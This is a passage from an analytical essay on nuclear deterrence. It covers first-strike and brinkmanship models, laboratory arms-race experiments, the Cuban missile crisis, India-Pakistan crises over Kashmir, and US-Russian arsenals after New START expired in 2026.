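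Which effect is larger depends on how much governments care about the future. Suppose the shield saves its owner 2 in each period of a war, but 12 in the first period if the war began with a surprise attack on the owner. The shield then reduces the owner's saving from striking first by 10. But the owner also benefits from the shield in every later period of a war it starts. If each period counts half as much as the one before, that later benefit is worth 2, which is less than 10, so the shield makes peace easier to keep. If each counts nine-tenths as much, it is worth 18, and the shield makes peace harder to keep. A shield is therefore more likely to be destabilising when governments are patient, unless it is far more useful against a surprise attack than in the rest of the war.

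Missile silos and submarines do not have this drawback, because they protect the weapons needed for retaliation but leave their owner's cities exposed to the rival's weapons.

A defensive alliance can also help if the ally will fight only when the other side attacked first, because it makes being attacked less harmful without protecting an aggressor. In the model, such an alliance has no effect when governments have full information and always helps when they may read the situation differently. The ally must, however, be able to tell who started the war.

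### When aggression breeds aggression

In all these models, a state has more reason to attack when its rival is more likely to attack. This is not always true in a dispute, because the other side may back down. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) works out when one side's aggression provokes the other's and when it discourages it.

In their model, two states each hold part of a disputed territory, and each can challenge the other by claiming more. If only one issues a challenge, the other can give way or fight, and the challenger may have an advantage from moving first. If both do, they fight. Each state knows what it would lose by issuing a challenge, but not what the other would lose by issuing one.

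For an example, let each state hold half the territory, and let the whole be worth 1 and half be worth 0.71, since the first half of something is usually worth more than the second. Leaving aside the cost of the challenge itself, the gains from challenging are:

| Cost of a fight | Challenger's chance of winning if it moves first | Gain if the rival also challenges | Gain if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
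| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.29 |

The first row is the only one in which a state gains more by challenging an aggressive rival than a quiet one. Fighting does little harm there, and a state that lets its rival move first will probably lose everything. In the second row, a state can wait for its rival's challenge because moving first brings no advantage. In the third, a fight would do so much harm that a state would rather give way.

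So aggression by one state encourages aggression by its rival when conflict does little damage and the first mover has a large advantage. This result also depends on the second half of the territory being worth less than the first. If a state cares mainly about having all the territory, perhaps for prestige, it will take more risks to gain the rest than to keep what it has, and its rival's aggression will discourage it from being aggressive.

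Because nuclear war would be so destructive, Baliga and Sjöström see the Cold War largely as a series of games of chicken, in which each side pushed forward where it expected the other to yield. In their model, a state can always avoid a fight by not challenging and then giving way. But they note that a state can't avoid a surprise attack this way, so if striking first brings a large advantage, aggression can provoke aggression even when war would be extremely destructive. A crisis can therefore begin as a game of chicken and become Schelling's problem once either side starts to fear an attack on its weapons.

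### An arms race in the laboratory

Experiments can test how much of this fear people feel. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, recruited 228 undergraduates at Monash University in Australia and put them in pairs for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12 rounds, each player earned money from a lottery, mostly between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40, and could buy one "rocket" (called a "token" in the instructions) for AU$1. In any round, a player could also pay AU$1.50 to strike.

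If the striker had more rockets, the other player lost all earlier lottery earnings and 90 per cent of future ones, and could not strike back. If the striker had fewer, only the striker suffered these losses, and if they had the same number, both did. Nobody could make money by striking, so players who cared only about money, and trusted each other to do the same, would never have bought or used a rocket.

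The experiment had four versions:

| Version | Pairs | Pairs with a strike | Average spending on rockets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal start, rockets visible | 29 | 13 (45%) | AU$7.22 |
| Equal start, rockets hidden | 29 | 3 (10%) | AU$7.60 |
| One player half a rocket ahead, visible | 30 | 21 (70%) | AU$2.43 |
| Same, with trade | 26 | 7 (27%) | AU$3.27 |

In the first version, 12 pairs bought rockets in every round, stayed level to the end and never fought. In the other 17 pairs, one player got ahead at some point, and 13 of those players struck, nine immediately. In a survey afterwards, 82 per cent of those who had bought rockets in the first two versions said they did so for security, and fewer than 5 per cent said they had wanted to strike.

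Even a slight fear of being struck later could give a player who was ahead reason to attack. If a later strike would cost the player AU$25, paying AU$1.50 to rule it out was worthwhile once its probability exceeded 0.06. The player who was attacked could not retaliate, a situation that survivable forces prevent.

The result with hidden rockets is some evidence against the idea that visibility helps keep the peace. In 16 of those pairs one player was ahead at some point, but no player attacked while ahead. When players could see each other's rockets, the leader knew that an attack would work, whereas with hidden rockets any attack might destroy the attacker. This fits the earlier distinction between revealing how many missiles a state has and revealing where they are, because information that shows a rival when a strike would succeed is dangerous. But hiding the rockets did not make the arms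 race cheaper.

In the version with an unequal start, an initial lead made strikes more common. This seems to contradict Chassang and Padró i Miquel, but their argument requires that the weaker player be able to hurt a stronger one who attacks, which was impossible in this experiment. The size of the gap also mattered as they would expect, since a player with a comfortable lead had less to fear. Of the 21 strikes, 15 came when the players were only half a rocket apart, while seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half.

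In the trading version, the players could also divide AU$7 in each round, as long as neither had struck. They nearly always agreed, usually on an equal split. Striking meant giving up that income, and the share of pairs in which a player struck fell from 70 to 27 per cent.

### Other first-strike experiments

In an earlier experiment without rockets, *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (2014), Abbink and de Haan let either player disable the other in any round, which wiped out the victim's earnings and removed the threat the victim posed. They found no pure nastiness but a strong fear of it, and hostility fell considerably when players could build up trust. According to Abbink, Dong and Huang, fear led up to 80 per cent of participants to strike.

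Other researchers have used a much shorter version called the preemptive strike game. In *Vasopressin enhances human preemptive strike in both males and females*, each player started with 3,000 yen and had 15 seconds to press a red button. If neither pressed it, both kept everything. The first to press it paid 700 yen. In *The Preemptive Strike Game*, Simunovic found that in some circumstances people pay to attack because they believe they need to defend themselves, even though they would earn more by doing nothing.

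Researchers can separate fear from spite by comparing games in which both players can attack with games in which only one can. In *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior*, 57 per cent of participants attacked when both players could, and 32 per cent attacked when the other player was harmless. Fear seems to explain the difference, but something else must explain the attacks on harmless players. When participants had a blue button for a defensive strike as well as the red attack button, and both players could attack, 13 per cent pressed red and 46 per cent pressed blue. Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi (2017), in *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression*, tested 176 people and likewise found that fear led to attacks between groups and spite did not.

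National rivalry made some difference. *War or Peace?* describes an experiment with American, Chinese and Japanese participants. In each country, most of those who had pressed the red button switched to the blue one when they could. Chinese and Japanese participants were more likely to stay with red against each other than against Americans, but even then only 15 per cent of the 106 Chinese and 24 per cent of the 99 Japanese did so.

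### Shifting power in the laboratory

A few experiments deal with the commitment problem between a rising and a declining state. In *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022), a rising player made two offers to a declining one, who could accept or fight each time. Between the offers, the chance of winning a fight shifted towards the rising player. Fights were rarer when the shift was smaller and when the rising player could make a binding commitment, as Fearon's theory predicts. They were also rarer when the players could communicate or met repeatedly.

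Repeated dealings do not always help, however. Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, tested a model in which a longer future leads to worse outcomes when bargaining strength is changing, because the declining side has more to lose by letting the change happen. McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, found that participants chose risky conflict more often as the future became more important. In their experiment, winning a conflict improved a player's later position, so a longer future made winning more valuable. Repeated meetings can build trust, but that probably helps little if one fight can settle who is stronger from then on.

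### What students can show about states

The experiments show that fear can be enough to cause attacks, even when nobody can gain from one. They are also good at showing which changes make attacks more or less common, because experimenters can change one rule at a time. These comparisons still need some caution, since the arms-race experiment had only 26 to 30 pairs in each version and the difference between equal and unequal starts was only just statistically significant.

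The percentages are very weak evidence of how often states would attack. Of the pairs with an unequal start, 70 per cent ended in a strike, although the lead was only half a rocket. The United States had a much greater lead in nuclear weapons in the late 1940s and did not strike. A student who struck an anonymous partner gained a little money and faced no threat comparable to the Red Army.

Governments also decide in groups and with expert advice. Abbink, Dong and Huang suggest that this might bring them closer to the peaceful outcome that theory predicts, but that even a small doubt about the other side's rationality could upset it. But groups do not always attack less than individuals. In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016) found the highest rate of attack when a group of three faced one person.

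In the basic model, higher stakes alone do not make states more careful, because multiplying every gain and loss by a million leaves the threshold for *q* unchanged. The threshold depends on how the loss from a needless attack compares with the loss avoided by striking first. A needless attack cost a student with more rockets AU$1.50, while a state that attacked a survivable nuclear force would probably lose many of its cities.

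## Unequal stakes in Cuba, 1962, and Kashmir since 1999

In most of the examples so far, both sides would gain and lose the same amounts. This is seldom true of real rivals. "Symmetric stakes" can mean either that two states would lose about the same amount in a war or that they care to a similar degree about the matter in dispute.

Two rivals can both do better to wait even if one would lose more from nuclear war than the other, as long as both would lose a great deal. In the basic model, this holds when each one's chance of disarming the other stays below its own threshold. If winning a dispute is worth 60 to a state, doubling its loss from nuclear war from 1,000 to 2,000 raises that threshold only from 0.94 to 0.97.

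Equal interest in the dispute can make a crisis more likely because of how states pressure each other when a war would be too damaging for either.

### A contest in accepting risk

A state that cannot disarm its rival cannot credibly threaten to start a nuclear war, because the war would destroy it too. Schelling argued that it can still threaten to do something that might lead to war by accident. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, turns this idea, called *brinkmanship*, into a formal model. Each side takes steps that raise the risk of losing control, such as alerting its forces or fighting a limited war, and hopes that the other will back down first. Even a government that hates raising the risk may prefer it to giving in.

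Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. An intense conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which the bids are risks of nuclear war, so a weaker state that cares more may outbid a stronger one. In an ordinary auction only the winner pays, but here both sides run the risk that has built up by the time one of them quits.

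A state's *resolve* is the highest risk of war it would run in order to win. At a risk *r*, it does at least as well by holding on as by conceding if

(1 − *r*) × win + *r* × war ≥ concede,

so the highest acceptable risk is

(win − concede) / (win − war).

| Value of winning | Value of conceding | Value of war | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −10 | −1,000 | 2.9% |
| 60 | −40 | −1,000 | 9.4% |
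| 60 | −40 | −2,000 | 4.9% |

If the states in the first two rows face each other and both know these numbers, there should be no crisis. The first state knows that the second will accept more risk than it will, so it gives way at the start and runs no risk. It does not need the exact numbers, as long as it knows which side is more resolute.

Suppose both states are like the one in the second row, and neither knows how resolute the other is. Each considers a step that carries a 1 per cent risk of war, after which it will concede if the other has not. If the other side yields with probability *y*, the step is worth −10 + 0.99 × (100*y* − 40). This is better than conceding at once if *y* is above about 0.10. Each government can easily believe the other is at least that likely to yield, so both take the step. When the stakes are equal, neither can foresee who will give way, and they may have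 to find out by running risks.

States usually run much less risk than they would accept if they were sure of winning. In one of Powell's examples, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 per cent or less. A state whose own resolve is 10 per cent then stops at a risk of about 1.5 per cent. Powell also cites a result by the economist Barry Nalebuff that when such a crisis becomes dangerous more quickly, states quit sooner, which leaves the total risk the same.

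Brinkmanship is therefore safest when one side clearly cares more, though the other side then loses the dispute. This stability tends to protect existing borders if the defender cares more. Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) finds that a challenger commits less military power when resolve is more likely to favour the defender.

### Cuba

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. On 22 October President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of the island and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles.

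In 1962, the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. According to *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), the United States could have launched 1,000 to 2,000 warheads at the Soviet Union, mostly from more than 500 bombers and 200 ICBMs. The Soviet Union had 160 bombers to carry about 260 warheads, 38 ICBMs, and 48 submarines armed with nuclear missiles.

Soviet forces were vulnerable, but an American attack would have had to destroy nearly all of them. If it had a 0.95 chance of destroying each ICBM, its chance of destroying all 38 would have been 0.95³⁸, or about 0.14. The bombers and submarines would still have remained. The Americans did not know where all the Soviet warheads were. In 1961 the senior American military officer had told Kennedy to expect some Soviet long-range weapons to strike the United States even if it attacked first. Kennedy did not think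 the American lead made much difference. "They've got enough to blow us up now anyway," he said.

It is harder to say how much each side cared about Cuba. Accepting the missiles would have exposed more of the United States to attack. It would also have damaged Kennedy's credibility, because he had publicly warned in September that the country would do whatever was necessary to protect its security. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had an ally to protect and saw in the missiles a quick way to reduce the American lead. He had expected the United States not to risk war once they were in place. American officials disagreed about how much the missiles mattered to Moscow, which is the sort of uncertainty that produces a crisis in Powell's model.

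Both governments then raised the risk of nuclear war. The United States put its nuclear forces on DEFCON 2, one level short of general war, partly so that the Soviets would notice. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Powell cites, finds that leading American officials knowingly accepted some of this risk and used it to influence Soviet choices.

Unlike the bidders in Powell's model, Kennedy and Khrushchev did not know how much risk they were running, and neither had chosen some of the risks they ran. When an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, the fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear missiles that their pilots had authority to use. American ships dropped depth charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it had a nuclear torpedo, and its commander ordered his officers to get the torpedo ready.

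The crisis ended with a bargain that was only partly public. On 26 October Khrushchev offered to remove the missiles if the United States lifted the blockade and promised not to invade Cuba. In a second letter the next day, he also demanded the removal of American Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Kennedy publicly accepted the first offer and privately agreed to remove the Jupiters. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal on 28 October.

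No treaty bound either side to these terms, but the United States removed the Jupiters by the following April and never invaded Cuba. It gave up little by keeping the bargain, since a Polaris submarine in the Mediterranean could take over the Jupiters' role. Breaking the bargain could also have restarted the crisis.

Such a bargain also reduces the risk that each side is willing to run. If a concession from the other side raises the value of conceding from −40 to −5, the highest acceptable risk falls from 9.4 to 6.1 per cent. Secrecy helped Kennedy in a similar way by letting him give up the Jupiters without appearing to yield.

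*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* argues that American superiority cannot easily explain an outcome that left the Soviet Union better off than before the crisis. Greater American resolve is hard to test as an explanation because historians have to judge who cared more partly by who gave way, and both sides gave something up.

### Kashmir

India and Pakistan have fought over Kashmir since 1947, and both openly tested nuclear weapons in 1998. No agreement limits their arsenals, although in 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations.

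In May 1999 Pakistani troops and guerrillas crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between India and Pakistan, and occupied positions near Kargil. India sent in its army and air force but ordered them to stay on its own side of the line. The government kept to this order even though crossing would have helped militarily and staying back meant heavier casualties. In 1965 and 1971, before either country had nuclear weapons, India had invaded Pakistan with little hesitation.

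Nuclear weapons influenced this decision. Pakistan's foreign secretary publicly warned that his country might use any weapon it had to defend its territory. When the Indian army chief suggested that a second front might become necessary, Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee replied, "but General Sahib, they have a nuclear bomb!" Pakistan also held back, keeping its reserves out of the fighting, not using air power across the line and not trying to cut the Indian highway through Kargil. By early July it was close to defeat, and it agreed to withdraw under American pressure.

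*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* attributes India's success to its stronger conventional forces and suggests that Pakistan was probably the more resolute side, since it had been willing to start the conflict. But resolve depends on what a state stands to lose, and the stakes probably changed at the Line of Control. On the Indian side of the line, India was recovering territory it had previously held, while Pakistan risked only the failure of a raid. Pakistan would have had far more at stake if Indian troops had invaded it. A Pakistani general had publicly said that Pakistan could use nuclear weapons if it lost a large part of its territory or armed forces. The line therefore showed both governments fairly well where the balance of interest changed, and it was as simple and recognisable as Schelling thought unwritten limits should be.

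The line limited the fighting less in later crises. In 2016 India announced that its soldiers had raided militants across it, and in February 2019 Indian aircraft bombed a target in Pakistan itself. In May 2025, after gunmen had killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India attacked sites in both Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. Four days of missile, drone and air strikes followed, including attacks on air bases, before a ceasefire on 10 May.

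Nautilus Institute's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2026) concludes that nuclear deterrence has undoubtedly helped to prevent a full-scale war between India and Pakistan since 1998. It has not kept their limited conflicts within the limits observed in 1999. One reason may be that missiles and drones let India hit Pakistan without sending in an army. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a state can coerce a nuclear rival only if it has a conventional option that can succeed without crossing the state's own escalation threshold. Having more such options makes limited attacks easier to contemplate. But each time a government safely exceeds an old limit, both sides become less sure where the real limit is.

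### The stability–instability paradox

In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder argued that a stable nuclear balance could make smaller wars more likely. If neither side expects a conventional conflict to turn nuclear, both have less reason to avoid one. This became known as the *stability–instability paradox*.

It does not apply equally to every nuclear crisis. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* sorts crises by whether either side has a strong incentive to use nuclear weapons first and by how well leaders can control escalation:

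| Incentive to use nuclear weapons first | Escalation easier to control | Escalation harder to control |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Doklam, 2017 | Cuba, 1962 |
| Strong | Kargil, 1999 | A possible war between the United States and North Korea |

Doklam, a standoff between Indian and Chinese troops near Bhutan, matches the situation Snyder had in mind. Both countries had promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and neither seems to have worried much that the other would. Kargil, often cited as an example of the paradox, fits less well because Pakistan was threatening to use nuclear weapons first to make up for its weaker army.

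The draft paper *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Kroenig and Trager, 2015) gives the paradox a formal basis. Suppose a state holds half of a disputed territory, worth 0.5, and expects 0.55 from a conventional war. Once war begins, either side can launch a nuclear first strike. If the state's strike has a 0.6 probability of winning, and its expected loss from nuclear war is 10 times the probability of failure, striking is worth 0.6 − 4 = −3.4. The war would stay conventional, and 0.55 is more than 0.5, so the state starts it. If the probability of winning rises to 0.97, striking is worth 0.97 − 0.3 = 0.67, more than the 0.55 from fighting conventionally. The rival would foresee this and strike too. Both would then be worse off than at peace, so neither starts a conventional war.

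In this model, a nuclear attack can happen only after a conventional war has begun, which makes vulnerable nuclear forces look safer than they are. In the basic model, however, a 0.97 chance of disarming a rival could be reason enough to attack in peacetime.

Kroenig and Trager also tested the paradox on pairs of nuclear-armed states between 1950 and 1992, counting each pair once a year. They called a pair stable if each state could deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland. Stable pairs had a military dispute in 10 per cent of 306 observations, and unstable pairs in 4 per cent of 318. After allowing for distance, trade and other factors, they estimated that stability raised the yearly chance of a dispute about tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.5 per cent.

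This is some evidence for the paradox, but the uncertainty ranges of those two estimates overlap heavily. The data end before Kargil, and many of the disputes they cover were only threats or shows of force. The main measure records whether weapons could reach the other country, but not whether they would survive an attack, although two other measures gave similar results.

Formal models also differ on what a less stable nuclear balance does. In Kroenig and Trager's model, it makes conventional war less likely. In his 2015 model, Powell assumes that using more force raises the risk of nuclear escalation. When that risk rises more steeply, states fight fewer large conflicts but more small ones. The restraint at Kargil fits Powell's result well.

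Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, assumes that the nuclear danger depends mainly on how long a war lasts, because a longer war allows more time for accidents. Evenly matched armies fight longer. By Schram's formula, if an even fight has a 10 per cent chance of ending in a nuclear exchange, a fight that one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning has just under a 4 per cent chance. In this model, nuclear risk makes war rarer, but it can lead a state that expects to fight to send less force or more, whichever ends the war sooner. If so, the paradox may be wrong to predict restrained, limited wars.

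Schram's examples include India's decision in August 2019 to end the autonomy of the part of Kashmir it governed. India sent in 40,000 to 45,000 extra soldiers and police, which made a Pakistani challenge much less promising. Pakistan's prime minister, Imran Khan, asked his critics whether they wanted him to go to war. Schram acknowledges that India's internal discussions are not public, and the government also had an obvious reason to expect local unrest. The case is consistent with the theory, but it is weak evidence that nuclear risk drove the decision.

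Powell and Schram disagree largely about whether more force or more time creates the greater danger. The May 2025 conflict was much shorter than the Kargil war but reached much deeper into Pakistan, so it could support either view.

### Does nuclear superiority win crises?

Superiority could affect resolve by making nuclear war less damaging for the stronger side. In the second row of the earlier table, a larger arsenal that cut the loss from war from 1,000 to 500 would raise the highest acceptable risk from 9.4 to 17.9 per cent. One that cut the loss only to 900 would raise it to 10.4 per cent.

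Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, found that the state with more nuclear weapons was more likely to win a crisis. Kroenig's later chapter *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes* reports that states with nuclear superiority were more than ten times as likely to achieve their basic goals. In the same journal issue as the 2013 article, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001 and found that neither nuclear weapons nor nuclear superiority made such threats more successful. They counted demands backed by explicit threats, whereas a state can win one of Kroenig's crises without making any such demand.

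Kroenig's data set is also very small. Its 52 observations cover only 26 pairs of states, each counted once from each side. The two observations in a pair are not independent, because when one state wins, the other does not. The pairs come from only 20 crises, four of them in South Asia, according to South Asian Voices.

*Survivability not Superiority* (Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, 2013) found that Kroenig had tried to correct for this but made a coding error. His original analysis gave a *p*-value of 0.003, meaning that a result at least this strong would appear about three times in a thousand if superiority had no effect. Fixing the error raised the *p*-value to 0.039, and using a better method for small samples raised it to 0.072, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. A simpler test in Kroenig's article was significant only if India had the larger arsenal in its crises with Pakistan, which is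 doubtful for 1999.

Higgins and colleagues found a more consistent link between winning and having a secure second-strike capability. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few cases, which applies to their own result too. The data are too weak to show either that superiority wins crises or that it is useless.

Theory also gives reason to doubt that superiority matters much. In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Kroenig's later book, Charles Glaser, a scholar of nuclear strategy, argued that the book does not overcome the older case against superiority when each side can destroy the other. In that situation, a larger arsenal probably reduces the loss from war by something more like a tenth than a half. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* adds that having the larger arsenal does not make a nuclear-armed opponent less likely to start a crisis.

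The crises that occur are also an unusual sample. *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* finds that the state with the larger arsenal is more likely to win a crisis when the two arsenals are similar in size, but has no advantage when they are very unequal. Its explanation is that a much weaker state normally gives in before a crisis begins, because nuclear war could annihilate it, and resists mainly when giving in would also threaten its existence.

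Such a state can be extremely hard to intimidate. If winning is worth 60 and war is worth −1,000, a state that would lose 40 by conceding can accept a risk of war of up to 9.4 per cent. If it would lose 900, that limit rises to 91 per cent. A government that expects conceding to be almost as bad as nuclear war has little reason to back down, even if its rival has many more weapons.

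## The United States and Russia after New START, 2026

The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START), the last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country up to 1,550 deployed warheads on up to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. Each country could have up to 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry.

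New START was also the first treaty to let inspectors count the warheads on a missile directly. Those inspections ended long before the treaty's limits did. Liang and Kimball (2026) write in *New START on the Brink* that both governments paused them in 2020 because of the pandemic. In February 2023 Russia suspended inspections and data exchanges, and President Vladimir Putin said they would not resume unless the United States stopped supporting Ukraine.

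The treaty ran without inspectors for nearly six years, so the United States had to rely on satellites and other remote methods to check Russia's compliance. In January 2025 the State Department thought Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit during parts of 2024, but had high confidence that there had been no large-scale breach. Remote methods were good enough to detect a large breach, which matters most because a few dozen extra warheads would not let either country disarm the other.

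In *The Aftermath*, the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks nuclear arsenals, calls this the first time since 1972 without a treaty cap on such weapons. Strictly speaking, the 1972 limits on missiles expired in 1977, and the US Senate never ratified the treaty meant to replace them. Both governments kept observing limits informally, each on condition that the other did, until the United States stopped in 1986. Putin proposed a similar arrangement in September 2025.

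### Russia's offer and the reported handshake

Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for a year after it expired, without verification, if the United States "acts in a similar spirit". President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea. But the day before the treaty expired, the Russian foreign ministry said it had received no formal reply (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). When the treaty expired the next day, Trump called for a new and better one instead. This amounted to turning the offer down, as Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) describes it.

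That same day, the news site Axios reported that American and Russian representatives meeting in Abu Dhabi had discussed observing the limits informally for six months. Two days later, the podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described a reported "handshake deal". The evidence for a deal is thin. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not, and Axios noted that neither president had agreed to anything.

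Russian Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament on 11 February that Russia would respect the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. He added that there were reasons to believe the United States was in no hurry to do so. If Lavrov had received an American promise, he would probably have mentioned it. In November a Russian-led military alliance expressed regret that Putin's proposal had not been put into effect, according to Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026).

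The two sides seem to have discussed a six-month understanding but not reached one. Russia made a conditional public promise, and the United States neither accepted nor violated the condition.

### What each side has built

By early December 2026, neither government appears to have announced that it had added warheads to existing missiles, which experts call "uploading". In late October, Balzer (2026) still argued in *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* that the Trump administration "would be right" to do it, which suggests that no such order was public. Either side could have secretly uploaded a few warheads, since there are no inspectors to count them.

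Most of the other news concerns new missiles and submarines that the three largest nuclear powers had planned long before the treaty expired. The table combines recent developments listed in *STRATDELA #48* (STRATDELA Newsletter, 2026) with other reports.

| Country | Announced or expected | In service or done |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Sentinel land-based missile in the early 2030s, first Columbia submarine in 2028, possible reopening of a missile field in Montana | No known upload |
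| Russia | Sarmat heavy missile, expected in service soon | Another Yars missile loaded into a silo |
| China | No limits on its arsenal for now | DF-61 mobile missile declared operational in November |

The Yars was probably part of Russia's long replacement of older missiles, so it does not show that the force is growing. The American Sentinel missile programme is late. It lost an important development approval in a cost review and has had to seek it again, according to Losey (2026), *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*.

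American missile submarines may offer a better sign of intentions. To comply with New START, the navy disabled four of the 24 launch tubes on each. A July 2025 law provided $62 million to reopen them from March 2026, which could let the navy exceed the treaty's old limits. But *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries* (Howard, 2026) still counts 20 working tubes per submarine in October, so the navy had apparently not yet reopened any.

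Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, is harder to assess. Its most ambitious parts would be in space, and the Federation of American Scientists called some of them "fantastical" in February. Even an unbuilt shield can drive an arms race, because Russia and China have to order missiles years before they know whether it will work.

### How fast warheads could be added

Both countries have warheads in storage and missiles with room for more. These are the federation's estimates from February 2026:

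| Force | Possible increase | Time or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| American bombers | Up to 800 weapons | Days or weeks for those stored at bomber bases |
| American submarines | 400–500 warheads (800–900 at most) | Many months, as each submarine has to return to port |
| American land-based missiles | Up to 400 warheads | Much money and labour, and several years to refill 50 empty silos |
| Russian land-based missiles | About 400 warheads | Constraints similar to the American ones |
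| Russian submarines | 200–300 warheads | Less choice of how many warheads to fire |
| Russian bombers | Hundreds of weapons | Fairly quick |

If the United States and Russia loaded as many warheads as they could, their deployed arsenals could nearly double, though the Federation of American Scientists thinks this highly unlikely. Fully loaded submarines would be awkward to use because a crew could not launch fewer than eight warheads at a time. Loaded bombers would be more exposed to accidents and terrorist attacks.

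Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators of New START, warned senators in February that Russia could sprint ahead if the United States ignored Putin's offer and began uploading. The federation's totals show that Russia has no more room to upload than the United States does, so her warning is probably about how fast Russia could do it. The warning also gives Washington a reason to wait, since an American upload would release Russia from Lavrov's promise.

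### Whether more warheads would help

Extra warheads would add very little to the United States' ability to retaliate. An American submarine with 20 missiles and four or five warheads on each carries 80 to 100 warheads. Five such submarines at sea would carry 400 to 500, roughly the number McNamara thought would devastate the Soviet Union, though these warheads are smaller than the ones he assumed. As in the 1960s, the United States would not need to match a Russian increase to be able to retaliate, because 700 more warheads would not help Russia find those submarines.

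Adding warheads to American silo missiles could make a first strike more attractive, as the first multiple-warhead missiles did. Each of the 400 missiles now carries one warhead, so an attacker who sent two warheads at each silo would use 800 to destroy at most 400. About half of the missiles could carry three warheads each. If the United States fully loaded those 200 missiles, an attacker could send 400 warheads at their silos and destroy up to 600.

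More warheads can help a government destroy its rival's weapons and so limit the damage to its own country, a mission planners call damage limitation. The number of warheads needed has no natural limit because it depends on the number of targets. At two warheads per silo, the United States would need another 200 warheads for every 100 silos China adds. Russia cannot easily tell whether those warheads are meant for China, so it also has a reason to respond.

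The best reason to expect American restraint to last is a Pentagon strategy review led by Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) describes the review, which will give less weight to damage limitation, according to NBC News. Colby said in August that neither the United States nor China can "absolutely dominate" because both have nuclear weapons. If that becomes policy, much of the case for a larger strategic force disappears. The association sees this as a possible way to avoid a strategic arms race with Russia and China.

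The same review would put more weight on tactical nuclear weapons and limited strikes in regional wars. Klippenstein (2026), in *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button*, quotes testimony in which Colby said the Pentagon was increasing the nuclear options available to the president. This could improve arms-race stability while making crises more dangerous. Correll says the aim is to make an enemy less willing to use such weapons. The association worries that the United States might come to rely on threatening to use them first.

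Others expect the restraint to fail, or want it to. A senior congressional staff member told NBC that the review was badly out of line with Trump's promises about the nuclear deterrent. Supporters of a larger force argue that the United States cannot credibly threaten limited nuclear use unless it would also have the advantage in an all-out war. The State Department's senior arms control official, Thomas DiNanno, said in February that the country could use its reserve capacity if the president ordered it. In 2024, before Trump returned to office, a Biden White House official said the United States might need more deployed warheads in the coming years unless its adversaries changed course.

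Russian officials treat such statements as evidence of American intentions. In Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026), Russia's envoy in Geneva blames the treaty's end on American readiness to use that capacity. Russia also has spare capacity. The federation expects both countries to plan for the worst now that they exchange less information. Uncertainty about German shipyards enlarged the British naval programme of 1909 in the same way.

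### A third arsenal

New START limited only the United States and Russia, but American planners now worry about China's arsenal as well. Outside estimates for early 2025 put China's stockpile at about 600 warheads, compared with roughly 3,700 for the United States and 4,300 for Russia. The United States wants any new agreement to include China because China's arsenal is growing quickly. China has long replied that the United States and Russia should make deep cuts first.

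Howard gives the numerical argument for building more. The US Navy is replacing 14 Ohio-class submarines with 12 Columbias, which have 16 missile tubes each, while official guidance calls for deterring Russia, China and North Korea at the same time. The replacement would reduce the number of tubes from the 280 in use under New START to 192, a cut of 31 per cent. The cut is 43 per cent if measured from the 336 tubes the Ohios had when new.

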